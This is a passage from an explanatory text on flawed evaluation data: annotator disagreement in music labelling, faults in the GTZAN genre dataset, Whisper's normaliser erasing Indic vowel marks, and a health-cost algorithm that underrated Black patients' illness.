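The most direct remedy is to store several references. Bittner and colleagues tested a note transcription program called Vocano against both of their musicians' annotations. Its F1 was 0.43 against the musician who separated ornaments and 0.49 against the one who merged them. When they used whichever annotation matched better for each recording, F1 rose to 0.50. They recommend this score if any style of transcription is acceptable. It doesn't penalise a program for choosing one reasonable style, but it lets a program change style from one recording to the next, which would be a problem for someone editing a songbook.

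Every extra reference takes more working time. The musicians in the chord study spent about 20 minutes per song, so four sets of labels for 50 songs took roughly 67 hours. Many developers merge the answers to keep a single, simple reference, but then they have to choose a merging rule. Martín-Morató and Mesaros (2021), in *What is the ground truth?*, had five students tag each of 3,930 short recordings of everyday places. If one student's tag was enough, 2,560 recordings counted as containing footsteps. If a majority had to agree, only 859 did. With a statistical method that gave more weight to students estimated to be reliable, the number was 1,969.

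When Martín-Morató and Mesaros kept only the students with the highest estimated reliability, agreement rose for most sounds but fell for footsteps. Averaging can also hide disagreement. In an earlier stage of the singing study, Wang and colleagues averaged five amateurs' scores for each performance. Most averages fell between 2 and 4, because one person's top score often cancelled out another's low one. A singer whom some people love and others dislike then looks the same as one whom everyone finds ordinary.

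A system can instead learn to give different people different answers. *Chord Label Personalization through Deep Learning of Integrated Harmonic Interval-based Representations* (2017), an earlier paper by members of the chord-labelling team, trains a network on several people's labels and uses it to label chords in a particular annotator's vocabulary. *Serenade* (2023) has the user label a few chords, and its model fills in the rest. Both approaches need some information about the user, and neither gives a single score for ranking systems.

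### Partial credit and the spread of human scores

Poltronieri and colleagues kept one reference answer but changed how closeness to it is measured. Their metric measures how far each note of a chord would have to move to match the reference, and gives more weight to dissonant differences. They also soften the training labels by moving some probability from the annotated answer to others that fit with it musically. Their model did particularly well on metrics that give partial credit, which is partly to be expected because it was trained with a similar idea of closeness. The weights come from studies of Western harmony, so they add another concept of musical similarity to the test, one that people may not share.

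Tralie and McFee (2019), in *Enhanced Hierarchical Music Structure Annotations via Feature Level Similarity Fusion*, compared a system with the spread of human answers on 884 SALAMI songs, each annotated by two people. Their metric measures how often two annotations agree on which of two moments in a song is more closely related to a third. For each song, they scored the annotators against each other and the system against both annotators. They compared the two sets of scores using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative curves, which is zero when the distributions are the same.

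The system averaged 0.658 on recall and the annotators 0.664, with a gap of 0.074 between the curves. The system was well behind on the combined measure, at 0.525 to 0.654, with a gap of 0.388. Tralie and McFee put more trust in recall, because their system divides songs into more levels than the annotators' two, which makes precision unreliable. The extra levels may also have made high recall easier to achieve. Because the gap is measured between whole distributions, a system could match the human spread while making its worst mistakes on songs that people find easy.

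### Choosing instead of scoring

Listeners who disagree on a score may still agree on which of two performances is better. For their final evaluation, Wang and colleagues had the system sort singers into high, medium and low groups, then drew one performance from each. A listener who did not know the scores judged whether the three showed a clear order of quality. The listener agreed with the system's order in 76.7% to 82.9% of cases, depending on which aspect of the singing was judged.

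This test doesn't require anyone to decide whether a singer deserves a 3 or a 4, and it suits a singing contest. It doesn't help a student who wants to know whether their breath control is good enough for an exam. Each system also needs a new round of listening, and the team acknowledges that this labour makes the test hard to scale. The training scores still came from a single expert, so the system may have learned that expert's taste even though the final test no longer used those scores as a reference.

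Asking listeners to compare two items does not remove disagreement either. Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2021), in *Perceptions of Diversity in Electronic Music*, asked people to choose the more varied of two lists of tracks. Listeners who knew more about the genre disagreed more with each other. Listeners in the piano transcription test also disagreed, especially on close pairs.

### When written rules settle the answer

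Some disagreements exist only because nobody told the annotators what to write down. If a publisher wants ornaments written as separate notes, one of the two vocadito musicians gave the right kind of answer. Bittner and colleagues recommend using only that musician's notes when an application needs fine detail, and only the other's when it needs a coarse transcription. A single reference is then legitimate, because the people who set the test have chosen which concept they want.

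There is evidence that rules and discussion can bring people's labels close together. Koops and colleagues cite a study in which De Clercq and Temperley agreed on 94.4% of chord roots in rock songs, far above the 76% in Koops and colleagues' own data. But De Clercq and Temperley had designed the study, and they discussed their labels and corrected what they considered errors. Their result shows that two people can learn to apply the same convention very consistently, but not that other musicians would hear the songs that way. Flexer and Grill also suggest that SALAMI's detailed guide may help explain why its annotators agreed well enough that programs still have room to improve.

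A rule has to settle what the annotators disagree about. The musicians who labelled "Super Freak" were also given written instructions, but they were told to choose chords for their own instrument, so a guitarist and a pianist had good reason to differ. Telling everyone to follow the bass would probably have raised their agreement, though a pianist who wanted to play along with the band might still have preferred the label A minor.

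## Genre labels and what classifiers learned from them

GTZAN was for years the most widely used public test set for music genre recognition. Its compiler, George Tzanetakis, was the only person who labelled it, so nobody can measure how far annotators agree on its labels. Researchers who tested on it wanted to know whether software could tell blues from country as a listener does, but the files record only which of ten folders Tzanetakis put each excerpt in.

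### A thousand excerpts in ten folders

GTZAN dates from 2002 and contains 1,000 thirty-second music excerpts, 100 each for blues, classical, country, disco, hip hop, jazz, metal, pop, reggae and rock. Tzanetakis deliberately mixed recordings of different sound quality. The files have names like *country.00015.wav*, and for ten years they came without a list of titles or performers. Bob Sturm, a researcher in machine listening, supplied that list and traced the collection's history in *The GTZAN dataset* (Sturm, 2013). GTZAN was freely available, and other people turned it into a benchmark, though Tzanetakis had not built it expressly for genre recognition.

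By 2012 the GTZAN dataset had appeared in 100 published studies, and 96 of them scored systems by comparing predicted labels with the stored ones. The best system that Tzanetakis and Perry Cook tested in 2002 got 61% right, and later papers reported 83% and 91%. Apart from his own work and one paper that cited it, Sturm found only five studies whose authors seemed to have listened to any of the music. One of the five reported an impression that no artist appeared twice.

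Sturm first assumed that the Country folder should contain music with typical country features, such as banjos and a twang in the singing. He dropped that assumption in *The State of the Art Ten Years After* (Sturm, 2014) and treated each folder name as shorthand for whatever criteria Tzanetakis applied, consistent or not. The Blues folder, for example, includes a good deal of cajun and zydeco, two kinds of dance music from Louisiana. A system could reproduce these labels perfectly and still apply "blues" differently from most people.

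### What Sturm found in the files

An audio fingerprinting service identified 606 of the excerpts. Sturm identified another 313 himself and could not name the remaining 81. He then compared the fingerprints of every pair of excerpts and listened to the pairs that matched.

| Fault | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same excerpt stored again | 50 | 13 Coleman Hawkins excerpts in Jazz appear twice |
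| A second excerpt from the same recording | 21 | Two passages of Vince Gill's "Never Knew Lonely" |
| Another version of the same song | 13 | Metallica's "Enter Sandman" and a parody of it |
| Possible mislabelling | 52 | A zydeco song in Country |
| Distortion | 15 | A reggae excerpt whose last 25 seconds are useless |

One excerpt of Queen's "Tie Your Mother Down" is filed under both Rock and Metal, so a system that always gives the same music the same label must get one of them wrong.

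The number of excerpts counted as mislabelled depends on the rule for finding them. Sturm used tags that listeners had attached to songs and artists on the music site last.fm, each with a count of the listeners who chose it. In 2014 he listed the common tags for each genre folder, then scored each excerpt against every folder by adding up the counts of its tags that were on that folder's list. "Johnnie Can't Dance" by Wayne Toups & Zydecajun, which is in the Country folder, scores 16 for Country and 150 for Blues because the Blues list includes "zydeco" and "cajun". This rule flagged 74 excerpts, and Sturm set aside 22 whose tags were missing or unreliable. His 2013 rule had flagged 93.

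He estimated that a system that followed the tags on the 52 doubtful excerpts and got everything else right would score only 94.8%. A higher score might therefore mean that a system had learned how Tzanetakis sorted the excerpts, as well as something about the music.

The excerpts also come from few artists, between 248 and 329. Nine acts supply all 100 blues excerpts, and Bob Marley supplies 35 of the 100 reggae excerpts. Sturm doesn't count this repetition of artists as a fault in itself, but it affected scores more than the repeated recordings did.

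### Keeping an artist on one side of the split

Researchers usually test a classifier by dividing a collection at random, training on one part and testing on the other. A random split of GTZAN almost certainly puts Marley excerpts in both parts. The classifier can then label his test excerpts correctly by matching his voice or the sound of his records, and a high score would be little evidence of how well it classifies other reggae singers. This shortcut works because artists often stay within one genre, as *Texture Selection for Automatic Music Genre Classification* (2019) points out. An *artist filter* prevents it by putting all of an artist's recordings in the same part.

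Sturm measured the effect on five systems. Three were simple classifiers that used the same sound measurements. One chose the label of the most similar training excerpts (nearest neighbour), and the other two compared an excerpt with a statistical summary of each genre. The fourth, SRCAM, rebuilt an excerpt as a mixture of a few training excerpts, using measurements modelled on human hearing. The fifth, MAPsCAT, used measurements from a mathematical technique called the scattering transform. He trained each system on half of GTZAN and tested it on the other half, with and without the repeated recordings, and with and without an artist filter.

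Removing the repeats mattered mainly for the nearest-neighbour classifier, whose accuracy fell from 63% to about 60%. When a copy of a test excerpt is in the training half, that classifier finds a perfect match. The artist filter lowered every system's accuracy, by 7 points for the least affected, 22 for SRCAM and 25 for MAPsCAT. SRCAM and MAPsCAT had both reached 83% in earlier tests, but with the filter both scored below 56%.

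Removing a shortcut accounts for only part of these falls. There were only nine blues acts to divide, so one half had four and the other had five. Four acts give a classifier very little blues to learn from, and SRCAM's F1 for that genre fell by 62 points. A larger collection would better show how well these methods handle unfamiliar artists.

Neural networks had the same problem. *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries* (2015) trained a network on a split of GTZAN that removes the known faults and puts no artist in both the training and test sets, then fed the network's output to a standard classifier. In most genres, the share of excerpts classified correctly was more than 30 percentage points lower than with a random split.

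### Do flawed labels still rank systems?

Reviewers of Sturm's work replied that every system faces the same faults, so the scores remain comparable even if they are all too high. This would be right if the faults raised every score by about the same amount, because the better system would still score higher.

Sturm tested the reply on his five systems. For each pair, he counted the excerpts that only one system classified correctly, then tested whether one system got more of these right than chance would explain. With random splits, SRCAM came first and MAPsCAT second, both clearly ahead of the three simple classifiers. With the artist filter, SRCAM was still first, but MAPsCAT did not differ significantly from two of the simple classifiers, and the nearest-neighbour classifier dropped to last.

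The reply was therefore right about the first-place system but not the second. The scattering transform's lead over much simpler measurements depended on having the same artists in the training and test data, so a researcher who relied on the random split would have wrongly concluded that it was a clear advance for genre recognition. Five systems and one hand-made artist split are too little evidence to estimate how often a ranking would change, but they show that testing systems on the same faulty data doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Researchers would have to run the systems again to find out which published rankings hold.

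### Clever Hans and a country song

An artist filter only removes a cue that somebody has already thought of. In his doctoral thesis, Rodriguez Algarra found that systems based on the scattering transform also used information in GTZAN at frequencies people can't hear. Such a cue can help a program match the labels even though it can't be part of what a listener means by disco.

Sturm calls a system that depends on such cues a "horse", after Clever Hans, a horse in Germany at the start of the twentieth century that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. According to Sturm's *How music listening programs can be easily fooled*, people tended to bow slightly when they asked a question and straighten up when Hans reached the right number, and he started and stopped tapping in response. He failed when he was blindfolded or when nobody present knew the answer. Testing him on more sums would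 not have exposed him, as long as the person asking knew the answer. In *On horses in MIR* (2014), Sturm defines a horse as a system that appears capable of a remarkable human feat but is "actually working by using irrelevant characteristics (confounds)".

One way to test whether a classifier recognizes genre is to change something that has no bearing on genre and see whether its answer changes. Sturm did this in *Two Systems for Automatic Music Genre Recognition* (2012) with SRCAM and AdaBFFs, a system that adds up the votes of thousands of very simple decision rules. In ordinary tests on GTZAN, SRCAM averaged 82% and AdaBFFs 78%.

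He trained both systems on all 1,000 excerpts, then gave them 30 seconds of "Big Balls in Cowtown", a Western swing song by Bob Wills and the Texas Playboys. Both classified it as country. He then passed the recording through a bank of 90 filters, each covering a narrow band of frequencies, and switched some of the bands off. This changes the tone much as a different radio or loudspeaker would, but leaves the tune, words and playing unchanged. He gave the filtered versions to both systems and looked for filter settings that changed their classifications.

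Under different filter settings, AdaBFFs assigned the song to each of the ten genres, and SRCAM assigned it to eight of them. Many of the changes to the audio were small. With most of the bands still on, AdaBFFs classified the song as disco, pop, reggae or rock, depending on the setting, and SRCAM classified it as disco, jazz, pop or reggae. Sturm got similar results with a metal song, a hip hop song and one of GTZAN's own blues excerpts, which the systems had all classified correctly before filtering.

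He searched for settings that would produce wrong answers, so the result doesn't measure how often an ordinary change of loudspeaker would cause one. It does show that both systems relied heavily on the balance of frequencies, which listeners largely ignore when naming a genre. A system that passed such a test might still depend on some other irrelevant cue, because a developer could make it steady under filtering by adding filtered copies to the training data.

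The method works for other labels too. Sturm describes a system that identified seven dance rhythms with 88% accuracy. In its test data each rhythm tended to have its own tempo, and when he changed the tempos slightly, the system did no better than chance. In *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification*, Qin and Lerch (2019) shifted the pitch of recordings to see whether a genre classifier depended on the instruments' tuning. Every such test requires someone to judge that the change doesn't affect the correct label. A slightly faster waltz is still a waltz, but a listener might label it differently if the tempo changed enough.

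Sturm also tested whether people could recognise what the systems had learned. He generated random mixtures of four loops from Apple's GarageBand music program and kept those, about one in five, that a system classified with great confidence. Listeners could not recognise the genres assigned to these mixtures. Some odd answers are to be expected because random mixtures are unlike anything in GTZAN, but a confidence score this easy to raise would be a poor reward for a program that composes music.

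Sturm accepts that a horse may be good enough for some applications, such as a musical water fountain, where any method that works will do. A musicologist tracing stylistic influence through an archive, however, would need a system that responds to the music.

### Genre tests for audio language models

Sturm wanted researchers to take GTZAN's contents into account rather than abandon the dataset, but few did. In *A Critical Survey of Research in Music Genre Recognition* (2024), Green, Sturm and colleagues reviewed 560 publications, nearly all from 2013 to 2022. GTZAN was still the most common dataset, appearing in 254 of the 545 experimental papers. They examined 250 papers that used it to report accuracy after Sturm had published the first list of faults. Of these, 188 did not mention the faults, and 46 mentioned them but used the dataset largely as before. Some of the 46 cited GTZAN's popularity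 as a benchmark, and one included the claim that "these small problems can not seriously damage our results". Only 15 papers used the ready-made split that corrects the faults, though a few others used their own. Sturm was counting responses to his own criticism, but the categories are simple enough for anyone to check.

Researchers have since used GTZAN to test general audio models. *AudioMarathon* (2025) plays excerpts to audio language models, which answer in text, and has them choose among four genres. *Continuous Audio Thinking for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy on a GTZAN "test" split. *MAEB* (2026), a benchmark for the numerical summaries that models make of recordings, lists GTZAN scores from 22.1 to 93.1. The highest, from Qwen2-Audio-7B, is less than two points below Sturm's estimate for a perfect system, so any further gain could come from matching doubtful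 labels.

Corrected versions of GTZAN are still not standard. The usual fault-filtered version has 930 excerpts, according to *Representation Learning of Music Using Artist Labels* (2017), but *Unify Variables in Neural Scaling Laws for General Audio Representations* (2025) describes its genre task as the uncorrected 1,000 tracks, 100 per genre. The word "test" doesn't identify which split a paper used, because researchers had already divided GTZAN in more than ten ways by 2012. Two other 2026 papers, *HalluAudio* and *The Interspeech 2026 Audio Encoder Capability Challenge for Large Audio Language Models*, cite Sturm's audits, so people who build audio benchmarks know about the faults. But most of the earlier papers that acknowledged the faults did nothing about them. Unless a paper names a corrected split, it is safest to assume that its GTZAN score includes the repeats and doubtful labels.

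The faults affect models differently. If developers train a classifier on some GTZAN excerpts and test it on others, shared artists can greatly raise its score. A language model that hasn't been trained on GTZAN doesn't benefit from that overlap, but it might identify a famous recording and repeat the genre that websites give for it. An artist filter within GTZAN would not prevent this. Doubtful labels affect both kinds of model. For example, a four-choice question about "Johnnie Can't Dance" is fair only if blues is not among the options.

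Newer tests avoid some of these problems. *FMA* (2016) is a larger collection with published splits, and each artist appears in only one of them. *Assessing Factual Music Comprehension in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) uses music from FMA and asks models for the genre twice, once with the right recording and once with a random one. If a model scores about as well with the random recording, its answers can't depend much on what it was played.

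## Speech recognition scores and Unicode marks

GTZAN's faults were in its stored excerpts and labels, but a score can also mislead when every stored answer is right. In speech recognition, scoring programs usually standardize the system's transcript and the reference transcript before comparing them. One widely copied routine for doing this erased many of the written vowels in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and related languages, which made published error rates for those languages much too low.

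### Counting wrong words

People who test speech recognition mostly want to know how many of the spoken words a system got wrong. The usual metric is the *word error rate* (WER). A program finds the smallest number of word edits that separates the system's transcript from the reference, then divides by the length of the reference:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words, and N the number of words in the reference. If someone says "the cat sat down" and the system writes "the cat sat town", one substitution in four words gives 25%. A system that adds many extra words can score above 100%.

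By default, the program counts "Colour," and "color" as different words. Researchers therefore *normalise* both texts first, for example by removing capitals and punctuation and choosing one spelling. This can change scores a great deal. In *Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription* (2025), a large speech model had a WER of 68.49% on cockpit recordings before normalisation and 52.08% after.

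Scoring transcripts without first converting numbers to a common format can also rank the worse system first. In *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, Kacprzak and Fraś (2026) tested a model that normally writes numbers as digits, with and without a prompt to write them as words. On English speeches from the European Parliament, with references that spelled numbers out, the prompt appeared to lower the word error rate slightly, from 8.46% to 8.38%. When they converted the numbers in both the references and the transcripts to digits, the unprompted model did better, at 7.87% against 8.36%. The prompt had made the model match the reference's format more often but recognise slightly fewer words correctly.

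### Letters and marks

Unicode, the standard that gives each character in a text file a numeric code, also assigns each one a category, such as letter, number, punctuation, symbol or *mark*. Marks attach to other characters. A file can store the é in *café* as a single letter or as a plain *e* followed by a combining accent, which is a mark. The two versions look the same on screen. English readers understand *cafe*, so a scoring program can usually drop the accent without harm.

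Deepgram, a speech recognition company, explains that Tamil writes each vowel either as its own letter or as a sign attached to a consonant. Unicode classes the attached signs as marks. Hindi works the same way. The letter द stands for *da*, and a vowel sign turns it into दा (*dā*) or दि (*di*). The words दान (*dān*, "gift") and दिन (*din*, "day") have the same two consonants and differ only in the vowel mark.

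Someone writing a normaliser needs to know whether a reader can do without a character. The character's Unicode category doesn't show this, because it records how the character combines with its neighbours.

### The normaliser released with Whisper

OpenAI released Whisper, a multilingual speech recognition model, in 2022. Whisper writes punctuation and capitals, which many earlier systems did not, so its developers needed a thorough normaliser to compare it with them. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, lists detailed rules for English. For other languages, the team cited a "lack of linguistic knowledge" and used a basic routine. It deletes text in brackets, replaces every mark, symbol and punctuation character with a space, converts the text to lower case and merges repeated spaces.

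The team called this an imperfect solution that would sometimes produce unexpected output. They also checked whether their normaliser unfairly favoured Whisper by comparing it with another project's. The differences they traced involved English contractions and ways of writing numbers and money, so the check could not have exposed a problem with Hindi vowels.

In the copy of the code that Debian distributes with its Linux system, the program joins each letter and accent into a single character, wherever Unicode has one, before it looks for marks. This explains why some languages were unaffected. Finnish *ä* becomes one letter and is kept. A comment in the code describes the function as "keeping diacritics", which is true for Finnish. Unicode has no single character for द with a vowel sign, so the sign remains a mark and the program replaces it with a space.

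Languages written in the Latin alphabet can also be affected. Yoruba, a Nigerian language, has the letter *ọ́*, with a dot below and a tone mark above. Unicode has a single character for *ọ* but none for *ọ́*, so the tone mark stays a separate character, which becomes a space and can split the word in two.

Suppose a speaker says *usne dān diyā*, "she gave a gift". One system writes *din* ("day") for *dān*, and another writes *dām* ("price"):

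| Text | Before | After the basic normaliser | WER before | WER after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | उसने दान दिया | उसन द न द य | – | – |
| System with *din* | उसने दिन दिया | उसन द न द य | 1/3 = 33% | 0/5 = 0% |
| System with *dām* | उसने दाम दिया | उसन द म द य | 1/3 = 33% | 1/5 = 20% |

The first error disappears because the normaliser makes *dān* and *din* identical. The second remains, but it counts for less because the normaliser has broken three words into five pieces. If a developer used this score as a reward, it would not train a system to distinguish *dān* from *din*.

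The pieces don't always lower the score. If a system gets every consonant of a long word wrong, one wrong word becomes several wrong pieces. The blogger thennal10 pointed out in *Whisper's evaluated metrics are kind of wrong for a bunch of languages* that the result is a mixture of a word error rate and a character error rate. OpenAI's paper explains that text was deliberately split into characters for Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Lao and Burmese, which do not separate words with spaces. It gives no explanation for Hindi, which does use spaces.

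### How much the scores improved

*What is lost in Normalization?* (Manohar, Pillai and Sherly, 2024) compares example sentences before and after normalisation, using a text similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. English scored 0.97 and Finnish 0.95, but Hindi scored 0.38, and Tamil, Malayalam and Thai scored 0.

They then ran Whisper-small on FLEURS, a public collection of recorded sentences in many languages, and calculated WER with and without the normaliser. They left out Thai, for which researchers usually report character errors. Because the original model was poor at Indian languages, they also tested versions that other developers had trained further on each language.

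| Language | Fall in WER, original model | Fall in WER, further-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5.1 points | 4.5 points |
| Finnish | 3.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Hindi | 21.9 points | 10.7 points |
| Tamil | 41.5 points | 21.3 points |
| Malayalam | 152.2 points | 34.1 points |

The Malayalam figure is possible because the original model produced so many extra words that its WER was 287.4% without normalisation. Malayalam words also tend to be long, so the routine breaks them into many pieces.

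Only part of each fall is artificial. The study compared normalised text with raw text, so the figures include the legitimate effect of ignoring punctuation. Results for English and Finnish suggest that this effect accounts for perhaps three to five points. For the further-trained Hindi model, about six to eight of the 10.7 points would then be artificial. This estimate is rough because the languages and models differ.

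The comparison by thennal10 comes closer to isolating the effect of the missing marks, because both sets of scores used normalised text. The blogger rescored the larger Whisper-medium on FLEURS in 18 languages, using a normaliser that kept the marks, and compared the results with OpenAI's. WER was higher than OpenAI's figure in 17 of the languages, rising from 26.8% to 58.1% for Hindi, from 23.1% to 54.9% for Tamil and from 28.2% to 41.8% for Urdu. Someone choosing transcription software by the published Hindi score would have expected about one error for every four words, but the rescored output had more than one for every two. WER for Sindhi fell from 147.0% to 129.6%, and thennal10 could not explain why.

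The routine spread beyond OpenAI. Manohar and colleagues found that Meta had used it to evaluate its MMS and Seamless speech models, and AssemblyAI had used it for Conformer-1. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had built it into its popular Transformers library.

### Leaderboards and normalisers since 2025

The best-known public ranking still follows Whisper's approach, but it mostly leaves out the languages that the mark rule damages. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems as of March 2026. Its multilingual ranking covers German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. Unicode has single characters for the usual accented letters in these languages, so the basic routine would leave those letters intact.

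The leaderboard's normaliser file, which Hugging Face (2022) copied mostly from OpenAI's code, still includes that routine. It also has a separate multilingual normaliser that strips accents by default, so the German words *schon* ("already") and *schön* ("beautiful") become the same. If the leaderboard used that default, a system could confuse them without lowering its score. The multilingual normaliser would also reduce both *dān* and *din* to द न, so adding Hindi to the leaderboard would require a different one.

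Developers who work on Indian languages have several replacements for Whisper's basic normaliser. PyPI's *A python package for whisper normalizer* now warns that using the basic routine "in your mother tongue might be a bad idea" and includes versions for Indian languages. Hindi needs such a version because some characters have several possible Unicode codes, and *Indic Languages Normalizer* picks one. *Breaking language barriers* (Suryan, 2025) used this kind of normalisation for a Hindi version of Whisper. For farmers' speech, *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (2026) uses a Hindi normaliser that handles variants such as a dot in place of a small curve, or a number in digits instead of words.

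A replacement normaliser can still merge too much. The Hindi normaliser in *Structured Sparsity and Weight-adaptive Pruning for Memory and Compute efficient Whisper models* (2025) keeps most marks but merges short and long *i* because they sound similar. If it does this to vowel signs as well as separate letters, *din* ("day") and *dīn* ("poor") become one word. The error rates it produces fall between those from Whisper's normaliser and those from an Indian-language one, but that doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Someone who reads Hindi would have to judge which merged words are harmless.

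Some recent benchmarks have an explicit rule to keep marks. *CamSpokenNLI* (2026), which covers two mixed languages of Cameroon, keeps every letter, digit and combining mark. Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji (2026) also keep marks when scoring African languages in *AfriSwitch*, and they criticise the common practice of stripping them. Without marks, the Yoruba spelling *igba* could mean "two hundred", "calabash", "time" or "garden egg". Linguists wrote a normaliser for each of the 12 languages in the *AfriSwitch* comparison, and native speakers checked the rules. The team didn't release the rules, so other researchers cannot check which spellings the rules merge.

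Removing marks can be reasonable in Arabic, where everyday writing usually omits short-vowel signs. A system that adds them and one that leaves them out may have recognised the same word. QCRI therefore removes them in its *ASR Leaderboard* for Arabic and English, and tells readers so. *Script collapse in multilingual ASR* (2026) varies its rules by language, stripping these signs from text in Arabic script but only punctuation and local digits from text in Indian scripts. A test of whether software could add vowel signs for language learners would have to keep them.

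### Accepting more than one spelling

Keeping every mark brings back the problem that normalisation was meant to solve. Indian languages often allow several spellings, especially for borrowed words, and writers can join or separate some words. In *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026) measured how far two human transcripts can differ. They asked experienced transcribers to correct a speech model's output in 22 languages, then compared the corrected texts with existing human transcripts of the same recordings. The average WER between them was 20.4%. Human mistakes and unclear audio caused some of this, but much of it came from equally valid spellings.

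The OIWER metric stores a list of acceptable spellings for each word or phrase in the reference. It accepts any spelling on the list and otherwise works like ordinary WER. A language model proposes the variants after reading the whole sentence, and native speakers correct the list. A careful reviewer would allow two spellings of a borrowed English word but not *din* for *dān*.

For the team's own model, the change lowered the error rate from 13.2% to 8.9% in Hindi and from 30.1% to 16.0% in Malayalam. It also narrowed the average gap between that model and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 18.1 points to 11.5, so more than a third of the apparent gap came from spelling conventions. OIWER was still 6.9 points higher on average than the error rate based on corrected output. The team attributes this difference to ambiguous audio, but the rate based on corrected output may also be too low, because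 a transcriber correcting a system's text can easily leave a doubtful word unchanged.

Listing variants takes 1.2 minutes per recording, compared with 2.4 for a second transcript, but someone has to do it for every test sentence. *SCRIBE* (Manohar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) instead uses general rules to accept plausible joined words. It keeps the vowel signs and counts errors in words, specialist terms, numbers and punctuation separately. On Malayalam legal dictation, one system had an ordinary WER of 44.52%. Its total error rate under SCRIBE was 30.30%, of which 15.96 points were wrong words and 12.12 were punctuation. Part of the drop comes from including punctuation marks in the denominator, which makes each error count for less.

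The team also asked linguists to rate the accuracy of the words. In Malayalam, SCRIBE's word errors correlated more strongly with these ratings (−0.36) than ordinary WER did (−0.18). The correlations are negative because more errors meant lower ratings. In Kannada, another language of southern India, the correlations were −0.48 for SCRIBE and −0.49 for ordinary WER, so the new rules brought no improvement there.

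*Voice of India* (2026), a larger benchmark, uses OIWER to compare commercial and open systems in 15 languages. The best system, Sarvam Audio, came first in 13 of them but still had error rates of 20.9% in Bhojpuri and 24.8% in Maithili. Comparing these rates with Whisper's published 26.8% for Hindi would be a poor measure of progress, because OIWER accepts valid alternative spellings, while Whisper's metric also ignored wrong vowels.

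## Medical records that store bills and treatment orders

Whisper's normaliser damaged transcripts that people had written to record speech, whereas developers of medical software often start with data that was collected for purposes other than recording illness. Hospital staff enter much of it so that an insurer will pay or a nurse will give a drug. Software trained on such data can predict bills or orders well but still misjudge who is ill.

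### What an insurance claim records

An insurance claim is a request for an insurer to pay for care. It lists the services a patient received, with codes for the conditions that justified them. A diabetes code therefore enters the claims data only after someone has diagnosed diabetes and billed for care. A person with diabetes who never sees a doctor has no such code and costs the insurer nothing.

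Hospitals usually want to predict illness or the need for care, while insurance claims record the care that people received and what it cost. Sick people tend to use more care, but spending also depends on whether a patient can take time off work, can get to a clinic and trusts the doctor there.

### Software that predicted cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to choose which patients to enrol. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. They had access to its inputs, its scores and data on the patients' later health, which outside researchers rarely get for commercial software.

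The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, all insured, between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of claims data, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues also compared laboratory results and vital signs, because a count of diagnoses misses undiagnosed illness. Black patients had higher cholesterol and more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

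The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap. They replaced the healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure depends on measuring illness by the number of chronic conditions, and no model the team trained changed the share as much.

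### Right about the bill, wrong about the illness

The software predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The team's test for bias compares average outcomes at the same score. If R is the score and Y is the outcome, there is no bias when

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

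where E means the average. This roughly holds when Y is next year's cost and fails when Y is the number of chronic conditions.

Both results are possible because Black patients generated an average of $1,801 a year less in costs than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose, with made-up figures, that each condition leads to $2,000 of care for a White patient and $1,500 for a Black patient. The software predicts $6,000 for a White patient with three conditions and for a Black patient with four, and both bills come to $6,000. The two patients get the same score although the Black patient is sicker, and more accurate cost predictions can't fix this because both predictions are already correct.

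Comparing average costs across the whole group would have hidden the problem. Black patients cost more overall than White patients ($8,442 a year against $7,540), but they also had more chronic conditions (1.90 against 1.20). They had higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, and lower costs for surgery and specialist care. Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical barriers such as transport and child care, and to problems in the relationship between doctors and Black patients. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when assigned a Black doctor.

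The manufacturer had sensible reasons to predict cost. The programmes partly aim to save money, and claims data record cost precisely. The Society of Actuaries had also used cost prediction to measure the accuracy of ten widely used products, including this one. Because its comparison also relied on cost, a product could do well in it while underestimating the needs of Black patients.

### The same patients with three different labels

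Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest, changing only the label between models. One predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table shows what share of each outcome came from the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

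| Label used in training | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting its own label but could also predict the others to some extent. The Black share of the top group varied much more than accuracy did, nearly doubling between the first model and the last. Someone who measured accuracy only by total cost would have picked the first model and missed this difference.

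A hospital still has to decide what the programme is for. Evidence suggests that these programmes mainly prevent medical crises and do not lower total spending, which is a reason to prefer avoidable cost or chronic conditions as the label.

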